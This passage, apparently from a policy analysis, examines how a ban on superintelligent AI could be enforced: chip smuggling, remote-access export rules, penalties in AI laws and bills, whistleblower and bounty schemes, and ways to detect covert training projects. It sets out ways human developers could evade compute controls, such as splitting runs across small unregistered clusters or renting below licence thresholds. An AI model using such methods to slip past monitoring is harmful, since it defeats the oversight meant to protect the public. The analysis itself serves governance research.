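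The markup gives a rough measure of how much the rule deters. Competition among dozens of dealers should push the markup down until it just covers the cost of smuggling, including the risk of punishment as the dealers see it. A markup of 28% to 100% would then mean the controls work like a tax of that size on the buyer. Such a tax discourages people who need chips for ordinary business, but a developer who expected a forbidden model to be worth many times the price of the chips would pay it.

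Smuggling also seems to respond to the size of the gain, as Becker's model predicts. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China while the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025. Demand on the black market appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, while penalties were rising steeply. This doesn't show that the penalties had no effect, since the reward for smuggling rose too and dealers may not yet have noticed the tougher enforcement.

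### A route that used to be lawful

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting time on them in other countries. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. Data centres grew quickly in Malaysia and its neighbours, partly to serve these customers.

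On 19 November 2026 a new rule began requiring licences for much of this business. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, though it exempts American companies that report their shipments.

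Earlier renting was therefore mostly not a failure of deterrence. Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia in 2025 were doing something the enforcing agency had said its rules did not cover, so they faced no threat of punishment. Adding rented chips to Epoch AI's total would make the controls look less effective at deterring violations than they were, although this gap in the rules did make the controls less effective at limiting China's compute.

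BIS now maintains that a licence has been required since 2023 where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some of the largest rental deals were violations, but the rules could hardly have deterred companies that sincerely read them differently.

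Stopping Chinese companies from lawfully renting foreign chips may also increase smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, most of it from Chinese-made chips and rented foreign ones. Companies that lose rented capacity will have more reason to pay for smuggled chips, as they did when the H20 was unavailable.

The new threshold is also too high to enforce a training cap like the one in the draft treaty. A company that rented 750 H100s could stay below it and still reach 10^24 operations in about 16 days at the chips' rated speed.

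### How far the comparison goes

Smugglers want money, and they will stop when their expected losses from being caught exceed the markup. A laboratory that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting power might continue at a risk that would deter a chip dealer. But an established AI company has far more to lose than Hao Global did, and it can't disappear and reopen under another name.

Chips are also easier to hide than an AI project. They fit in ordinary boxes, and a smuggler's part is over once a shipment changes hands, whereas a secret data centre has to stay in one place for months, with power, cooling and staff. But reporters found many chip dealers because dealers have to advertise, which a secret laboratory doesn't need to do while it has nothing to sell until its work is finished.

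Most importantly, buying smuggled chips differs from running a forbidden project. The buyers may be using the chips for lawful commercial services, and nothing inside China forbids the trade. One country imposes the export controls on goods bound for a rival that wants them. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to the limits and would have its own police and courts to enforce them. Smuggling figures can't show how many Chinese companies would defy their own government, or what would happen if that government secretly helped them.

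The smuggling cases show that a violator could probably get the hardware. One dealer described an order for 2,000 chips, twice the number in the hypothetical warehouse that breaks the draft treaty's cap. Inspectors tracking chips under a new treaty would also start with incomplete records, because smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents under false labels and destinations.

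## Which penalties and rewards could deter companies and their staff?

The AI laws already passed carry fines too small to deter a leading developer from a valuable covert project. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would impose much heavier penalties, with long prison terms and, in the American bill, the forced closure of companies. But even the heaviest penalty depends on someone discovering the project, and the people working on it are best placed to reveal it.

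### Fines in the current laws

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained this power in August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

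None of these laws forbids anyone to build a dangerous model. New York's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to file required reports or makes false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new company set up for a covert project would have no revenue. The European rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, which a covert developer might never do.

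If these laws covered covert development, the largest EU fine for a developer worth $1 trillion with $50 billion in yearly revenue (round figures for illustration) would be $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of the company's value. That fine would deter a covert project worth $1 billion to the company only if the chance of punishment over the project's life exceeded 67%. If the project were worth $10 billion, even certain punishment would not be enough. California's fines would match that gain only if the state proved 10,000 separate violations.

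Daily fines would add up during a long project. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Fines for a four-month training run would total at least $120 million, which is still small for a large AI company.

### Heavier penalties in the two bills

The Sanders–Casar bill would subject companies to what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a maximum the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties also cover attempts, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a project to succeed.

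According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive would therefore find it harder to escape punishment by choosing not to know what a team was doing. But researchers who misjudged what work was lawful could also face prison.

The British bill has even less chance of passing soon. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not back it, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

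ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence, and for intentionally working on automating AI research. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For the example company, that is $5 billion plus about $7 million a day. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, code, data and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction.

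Destroying the model matters because it takes away what the company gained. The table shows how likely punishment must be over the life of a project to deter the company, ignoring daily fines and prison. In the last two rows, the company also loses the gain.

| Maximum penalty | Cost to the example company | Chance needed to deter a $1 billion gain | Chance needed to deter a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
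| California, one violation | $1 million | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 67% | No chance is enough |
| UK bill, fine only | $5 billion | 20% | No chance is enough |
| UK bill, fine and destruction of the model | $5 billion plus the gain | 17% | 67% |
| US bill, forced dissolution | $1 trillion plus the gain | 0.1% | 1% |

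Dissolution looks like an overwhelming penalty in this example because the company has a trillion dollars to lose. If its managers thought success would also be worth a trillion dollars, the chance of being caught needed to deter them would rise to 50%. A start-up with few assets would lose little by being dissolved, however much it hoped to gain.

Under the British draft, concealing or destroying required records carries at most two years in prison, while the main offence carries up to life. As Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence implies, a guilty manager who expected an inspection would have good reason to destroy the evidence. The draft also excludes activities carried out wholly outside the UK, so a company could avoid it by moving the whole project abroad.

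### Fines, prison, licences and compute

Shareholders bear a company's fine even though they may know nothing about the project, whereas prison punishes the people who chose to break the rule. A company can reimburse an executive's fine or pay a bonus large enough to cover it, but it can't serve a prison sentence for them. The British draft extends criminal liability to anyone partly responsible for a company's offence and anyone who participates in it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in the offence, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider each person's seniority when sentencing.

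Losing a licence hurts a company with a lawful business to protect. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, advanced AI systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A company would never seek approval for a covert project, but it would risk its ordinary income if the regulator could suspend approval for its other products after discovering the project.

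Losing compute could penalize a company faster and cost it more than any fine now in force. If the example company lost all its compute for a month, it would lose about $4.2 billion in revenue, nearly three times the maximum EU fine. A year without compute would cost it $50 billion, enough to deter it from seeking a $10 billion gain if the chance of punishment were 20%. Cutting off the chips can also stop the forbidden training run, which no fine can do by itself.

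| Sanction | Does it work if the company cannot pay? | When could it take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Only up to what a court can collect | After a decision and any appeals, often years later |
| Prison | Yes, if the people are within reach of a court | Arrest soon after discovery, a sentence months or years later |
| Loss of licence | Only if the company has a lawful business to lose | Within days if a regulator can suspend first and hold a hearing later |
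| Loss of compute | Yes | Within hours for rented chips, or once enforcers reach chips the company owns |

The British draft would allow such quick action. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop using particular systems or equipment without first securing a conviction. This would require a reasonable belief that the company had broken the law, or was likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could give a similar order even to a company that had complied with every rule. That order could last up to six months and be renewed. The draft would also require compute providers to report any suspicion that a customer was using their chips to commit an offence.

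The most severe sanctions on companies hurt many innocent people, which may make governments reluctant to use them. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and the firm soon gave up auditing public companies. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, tens of thousands of employees had lost their jobs. An AI company whose models run in hospitals and banks might reasonably expect prosecutors to settle for a fine. Its managers would find it more believable that they could go to prison, or that the government would shut down only the forbidden project.

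### Why large projects are hard to keep secret

Suppose n people know enough to report a covert project, and each has a probability r of doing so within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report follows Stigler's formula for repeated offences, with people in place of offences:

1 − (1 − r)^n

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% yearly chance of reporting | Each has a 1% yearly chance | Each has a 5% yearly chance |
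|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If 100 people each have a 1% chance of exposing the project in a year, the chance that it is exposed is 63% over a year but only 28% over four months. If AI agents did enough of the work that the project needed only 20 people, the yearly figure would fall to 18%. The developer could also divide the work so that most staff never learned that the project was forbidden, and those staff wouldn't count towards n.

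The formula overstates the risk of exposure when colleagues think alike. Suppose that each person has a 2% chance of reporting in half of all covert projects, and no chance in the other half, where managers have hired only loyal believers. The average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of exposing a project with 100 people falls from 63% to 43%. A report also has to reach someone who believes it. If enforcers act on only half of reports, the original 63% falls to 39%.

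Nobody knows the value of r for an AI laboratory. It is probably not negligible, since several current employees of leading AI companies publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Fortune names a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But a manager staffing a secret project is unlikely to choose people who endorse a ban.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

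Reporting an employer can end someone's career. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than either the main securities regulator or the companies' auditors. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

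Their study, published in 2010, also suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees can often use this law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

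The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In its 2023 financial year it awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies it affected most. The programme therefore seems to have deterred some fraud as well as exposing it, but most fraud continued.

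AI whistleblower laws protect employees but don't pay them for reporting. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, or to use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law's specific protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer on a covert training team might not qualify. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

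Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue. An employee therefore could not bring a case under it and share the proceeds, as they could under the False Claims Act.

The British draft would create secure, anonymous reporting channels and make retaliation a crime. It would also give immunity to people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Without immunity, an engineer who had second thoughts after a month might be afraid to come forward, because the draft makes everyone who knowingly joins a forbidden project a criminal. But the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part of the bill about enforcement. The offence of developing superintelligence is in a different part, so the immunity may not cover it. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to stay silent until Parliament or the government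 clarified this.

Small fines also mean small rewards when informants are paid a share of the fine. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $10 million in future pay by reporting, and puts the chance of an award at 25%. The award would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting worthwhile on financial grounds alone. Thirty per cent of California's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000. The same share of the maximum EU fine on the example company would be $450 million. Larger fines could therefore increase detection as well as the penalty, provided that informants received a share. If the violator couldn't pay, the reward would have to come from public funds.

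### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes encourage offenders to report each other. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first company in a secret price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins. The other members face full penalties. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

Such a promise makes each conspirator worry about the rest. Suppose a manager in a covert project expects to gain g by staying silent, but will suffer a penalty F if someone else confesses first. If the chance of that is q, silence is worth (1 − q)g − qF on average. Confessing first is worth zero, or W if it earns a reward. The manager does better to confess when

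q > (g − W)/(g + F)

If g is $20 million and F is equivalent to losing $80 million, the manager should confess once the chance that a colleague will confess exceeds 20%. A reward of $15 million lowers this threshold to 5%. With a reward above $20 million, the manager gains by confessing even if every colleague is certain to stay silent.

Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the American leniency programme raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%. He had to infer both figures from a model, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, but the pattern of discoveries supports him. Discoveries rose soon after the programme began and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the authorities first caught existing cartels and fewer companies then started new ones.

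Maria Bigoni and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which participants could agree to fix prices. In the first, published in 2012, leniency for those who reported a cartel discouraged people from forming cartels, though the cartels that survived became more stable. When the first person to report also received a reward paid from the others' fines, prices fell to the competitive level. In the second, published in 2015, higher fines deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of finding them without a report. The participants seemed to fear betrayal by their partners. Heavy penalties may therefore deter conspiracies, whose members can betray one another, more than they deter ordinary crime.

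A cartel needs several companies, each of which can confess, whereas a covert AI project might involve only one. Leniency would then have to cover individuals and outside suppliers, such as the broker who bought the chips or the owner of the warehouse. The British draft would offer reduced liability to anyone who materially helped to expose another offender before coming under investigation. It doesn't limit the offer to the first person to come forward, so offenders would have less reason to confess quickly.

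### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system that would make informants the main enforcers. The law would set a fine for each offence, and whoever proved the offence in court would receive the fine. Everyone would have to carry insurance that covers any fine they incur, so that fines are paid even when violators don't have the money.

Suppose each person who knowingly works on a forbidden AI project owes a fine of $1 million. An employee who turns in a team of 10, including themselves, pays $1 million and collects the team's $10 million in fines, netting $9 million. In a team of 100, the net gain is $99 million. A bigger team has more potential informants, and each of them has more to gain. If the larger bounty raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.5% in the small team to 2% in the large one, the project's yearly chance of exposure would rise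 from 5% to 87%. These rates are invented, but they show how sharply the two effects together can raise the chance of exposure.

Insurers would also have a reason to look for violations. An insurer that estimated a 2% yearly chance of paying a researcher's $1 million fine would charge at least $20,000 a year. Someone who bought thousands of chips without a clear purpose would pay more or have to let the insurer inspect the chips. The policy would cover the person, who would need it whether or not a project existed, since a company can't insure a project it is hiding. To stop clients from breaking the law at the insurer's expense, Hanson would let insurers and clients agree in advance on punishments, including prison.

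Bounties would also avoid Tsebelis's paradox of penalties, because a bounty hunter, like Munich's transport operator, earns more when the fine goes up. William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out in 1975 that private enforcement could therefore become excessive. A government that raises a fine can save money by searching less, but private enforcers would search more. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may not mind this when violations are real, but they should worry about companies and staff who are accused by mistake.

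### False reports, entrapment and state secrets

Large bounties would attract false accusations. Suppose five of 1,000 AI companies have covert projects, and informants accuse three of those five and 2% of the rest. That makes about 23 accusations, only three of them correct. Investigators would spend most of their time on innocent companies, and any wrongful convictions would weaken deterrence. To discourage false accusations, governments could pay bounties only after a conviction, punish people who fabricate evidence, and require accusers to put down a deposit. A deposit would also discourage honest employees with little money, unless a lawyer or investor paid it for them.

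An informant might also instigate the violation they report. A bounty hunter could join a start-up, persuade its engineers to exceed a training cap and then report them. In American law, entrapment is generally a defence only when a government agent induced the crime, so the engineers might be unable to use it. Legislators could refuse to pay anyone who had proposed or led the violation. But the people who know most about a covert project are often those who helped to start it, which is why leniency programmes reward some people who are themselves guilty.

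A reward based on the fine can also encourage delay. Under the British draft, fines could grow with every day an offence continued, so an informant who received a percentage would earn more by waiting. The SEC can reduce an award if the informant delayed unreasonably. For AI, a better rule might be to pay the full reward for reports made before training starts and progressively less for those made as the run continues.

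Secrecy law is a harder obstacle for whistleblowers when a government runs or protects the project. American law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials to report a suspected crime. It does not similarly let them pass classified information to a foreign inspectorate, and anyone who did could be prosecuted for espionage. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, described the country's secret weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison. His disclosure came roughly two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bomb.

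A state that protects its own staff will not fine them or let a bounty hunter sue them. Informants there would need money from another country, a safe way out and a new home for their families. The US government's Rewards for Justice programme offers some precedent, since it pays people abroad for information about terrorism and North Korean sanctions evasion. A treaty could require each member to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws, but a government already violating the treaty would have good reason to ignore that requirement too.

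## How likely is it that a secret AI project would be found?

The chance of finding a secret AI project depends mostly on how many chips it uses. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these judgements, because no agency has yet had to hunt for a forbidden AI project.

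### Electricity, heat and satellite images

One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs substations and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and it gives off heat that thermal sensors can detect. Other heavy users of electricity need similar connections, so this evidence is mostly useful for choosing places to check. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to confirm that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

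These signals weaken quickly as sites get smaller. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. At the same power per chip, the thousand-chip warehouse that breaks the draft treaty's cap would need little more than 1 megawatt.

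Images and power data also can't show what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look the same from above as one used to train a forbidden model.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. They wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty. They argue that a developer could spread a training run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. They add that most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting them all would cause a lot of political trouble and reveal little. Advanced chips are also easier to track from the start, because fewer than 20 factories make them.

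They would still watch for new data centres, which they think might be enough to enforce a domestic law against companies. They worry about governments, which have more money and skill to keep a project secret.

The draft treaty shows how a chip register could work. Each member country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where possible. Each country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move.

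The draft would also make it harder for a laboratory to hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, because broken or surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites. The table compares their schedule with the time each site would need to reach the cap of 10^24 operations at the chips' rated speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time needed to reach the cap | When monitoring should begin |
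|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Within 2 years |

Monitoring would begin at about the time a site could first break the cap, except at the largest sites. A site with 100,000 chips could break it within hours, so governments would need to know where such sites were before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues expect governments to prepare by gathering intelligence and sharing information voluntarily.

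A chip register is weakest at tracking chips that already exist. Sales records show who first bought a chip, but smugglers have resold many under false names. Epoch AI's median estimate is that perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way. Researchers can check the records against estimates of the total. One ChinaTalk article counted the chips that China had obtained by every known route, and another estimated how many Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although the two writers had not shared their numbers beforehand. The second writer warned that both estimates could be wrong, with errors that happened to cancel out.

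But even a total accurate to within 1% could be off by 28,000 chips, enough to fill 28 of the thousand-chip warehouses. Comparing totals could reveal a very large hidden stock, but inspectors would need serial numbers and physical counts to notice a thousand missing chips.

### Inside declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It is harder to know what the chips are computing. In one method Scher and Thiergart describe, the owner records every job and inspectors check the records. The owner then has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run.

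Inspectors would need very complete records to rule out a secret training run. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At their rated speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of that total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time. They could check the records by repeating a sample of the jobs, but they would need computers that both governments trusted with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart think these computers could take years to build.

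A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Answering questions in text requires little data to pass in and out of a group, whereas training a large model across many groups requires a great deal. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could set up this limit with small changes to existing equipment if they had physical access.

Monitoring known sites can also hinder hidden projects. Scher points out that a team with a small secret cluster might develop a better training method there and then want a large declared cluster to make full use of it. Reviewers who checked the training code on declared clusters could notice an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. But they would miss a team that did all its training in secret.

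### Insiders, spies and research on a few chips

Many of the 28 ways Scher lists to check compliance with limits on AI research depend on knowing whom to watch. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and five to declared chips. Another three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Only eight are meant for covert projects, and one of those is for leaders to tell their own officials that taking part would be a serious offence.

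Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best of the eight methods. An insider can explain what a site is for, which a satellite can't. Intelligence agencies can look for signs of a project in hiring, payments for rented chips and communications. Investigators can then test a suspicion with interviews and search warrants. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though none ever has. Scher also lists lie detectors, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a failed test would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

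Past searches for secret weapons programmes used many of the same methods. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find, because only its chips and data centres have a noticeable physical presence, and much of the research needs few chips. He cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s could do that much computing in a day and a half.

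The draft treaty would also let anyone keep up to 16 chips unregistered, so owning a cluster of eight would be legal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Enforcers who found one would still have to show that its owner was using it for forbidden research.

Scher notes, however, that many ideas work well in experiments on a few chips but fail at larger scale, and that the benefits of some of the most important ones depend on how much compute the developer uses. A team that wanted to surpass the best existing models would therefore probably need a larger cluster at some point, which would raise its chance of being found. If AI systems did most of the research, the team would have fewer possible whistleblowers but would need more chips to run those systems.

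### The estimates in Plan A

The most specific estimates of how much compute a state could hide are connected with *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Under the plan, chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would register with a government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which regulators also track from factory to pharmacy.

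Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario team expects governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The team reasons that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

According to the plan's median estimate, China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute if it ran a covert project competently and started a year before the deal. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan well, and it counts only the compute China could take without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation.

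These figures are consistent if the 98.5% refers to all the chips in the world, because the missing 1.5% is then close to the top of the range. Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which is a much stronger claim. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 0.5% of the world total would mean hiding 5% of its own.

Tracing 98.5% of chips also does not imply a 98.5% chance of finding a covert project, because the chips that a government has carefully hidden would be the hardest to trace. A search could find nearly all the world's chips and still miss those used in the project.

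Whether 1.5% is a small remainder depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% is 3 million. At full speed, these could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about six minutes. The same tracing effort would therefore fail to enforce that cap. Plan A can tolerate a larger hidden stock because it allows the monitored projects to keep advancing, so a covert project would have to overtake them to gain a decisive lead.

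They expect a covert project to progress slowly. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million are used for AI research elsewhere. Alexander reports an estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. One reader asked why a covert project would take over ten years to do what an unrestrained company would have done in about one. They replied that compute drives much of the progress. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, the covert project would need 200 years to do one year of the others' work, so the estimate already assumes that better methods would make up for much of the shortage.

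Enforcers have many chances to find a slow project. If their chance of finding it is a steady 20% a year, it adds up to 89% over ten years, compared with 7% over a four-month training run. Even a 10% yearly chance adds up to 65% over the decade. As with other long searches, though, these figures are probably too high because they assume a steady rate.

One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal in the first ten years, or comes close enough to force the other side to act. He thinks the deal is more likely, at about 50%, to break down or seriously weaken for other reasons.

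The 20% can't be turned directly into a detection probability, because it also depends on how likely an attempt is. If there were a 50% chance that a government would start a serious covert project, a 20% overall risk would mean that such a project had a 40% chance of success. If the chance of an attempt were only 25%, the chance of success would be 80%. The same author says attempts may be unlikely, in which case his figure implies that he isn't very confident of stopping one.

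Some critics are more optimistic about detection. One puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, though he assumes a stricter agreement that would also require governments to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. He doubts that either government would attempt such a project, since both would fear AI and expect a violent response. He also believes that chips mostly wear out after about five years, so a long project would have to obtain new ones and risk discovery again. Another commenter replied that governments that fear AI would still be tempted to cheat, because each country could gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the agreement allowed.

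The critic gave no period for his 70% chance of detection. Spread evenly over ten years, it would mean an 11% chance each year, and over two years, a 45% chance each year. Only surveillance with the higher yearly chance would be of much use against a fast project.

### Combining sources

Enforcers would use several sources of evidence. Suppose chip records, power data and insiders each have a 40% chance of exposing a project within a year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 78%. If they are fully correlated, so that all three miss the same projects, the chance is 40%.

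Satellite images and power data both depend on the site being large, so a small site could escape both. Employee reports don't depend on size in the same way, so they would add more to satellite images than power data would.

Sources also tend to miss the same projects because some violators are better at hiding than others. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, and each of the three sources has a 70% chance of exposing any one of them. The other half are careful, and each source has only a 10% chance. Each source still exposes 40% of projects on average, but together the three expose 62%, not the 78% they would if they failed independently. They find 97% of the careless projects and 27% of the careful ones. A government with a good intelligence service would expect to be among the careful, so it would judge its risk of exposure by the 27% figure.

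Agencies can also use evidence from one source to direct their search of others. An unexplained power connection is weak evidence on its own, but an agency that finds one can learn whose employees to interview and whose chip purchases to check. Combining sources can therefore work better than the simple formula suggests, provided that agencies share what they know. Governments are often reluctant to share evidence because it can reveal how they obtained it.

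### What an alarm proves

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, and a monitoring system raises an alarm for 80% of countries that cheat and 10% of those that comply. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve cheating, and the system would raise an alarm in 40 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 95 of the 950 cases where the country was complying. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so the chance that a country was cheating, given an alarm, would be about 30%.

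A government that punished after every alarm would therefore punish an innocent country about 70% of the time, which would be unjust and would weaken deterrence. If the system ran once a year, a country that complied for ten years would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose inspectors follow every alarm with a test of the same accuracy, and governments punish only when both are positive. A country with two positive results then has a 77% chance of being guilty. The share of violators who face punishment falls from 80% to 64%, but the share of honest countries that face it falls from 10% to 1%.

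Deterrence depends on the gap between these two shares, which shrinks only from 70 to 63 percentage points, so the penalty needed to deter a $10 billion gain rises from about $14 billion to $16 billion. That increase seems small compared with the benefit of sparing nine out of ten of the innocent. But if the second test used the same satellite image as the first, it would add almost nothing.

The second test also takes time. If it took a month and the project needed only four, much of the response window would be gone. Governments could respond to a first alarm with reversible steps, such as demanding an inspection or suspending chip deliveries, and wait for confirmation before imposing heavier sanctions. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be evidence. If 90% of violators refused, and 20% of honest countries did so to protect military secrets, a refusal after the first alarm would raise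 the chance of guilt from 30% to about 65%.

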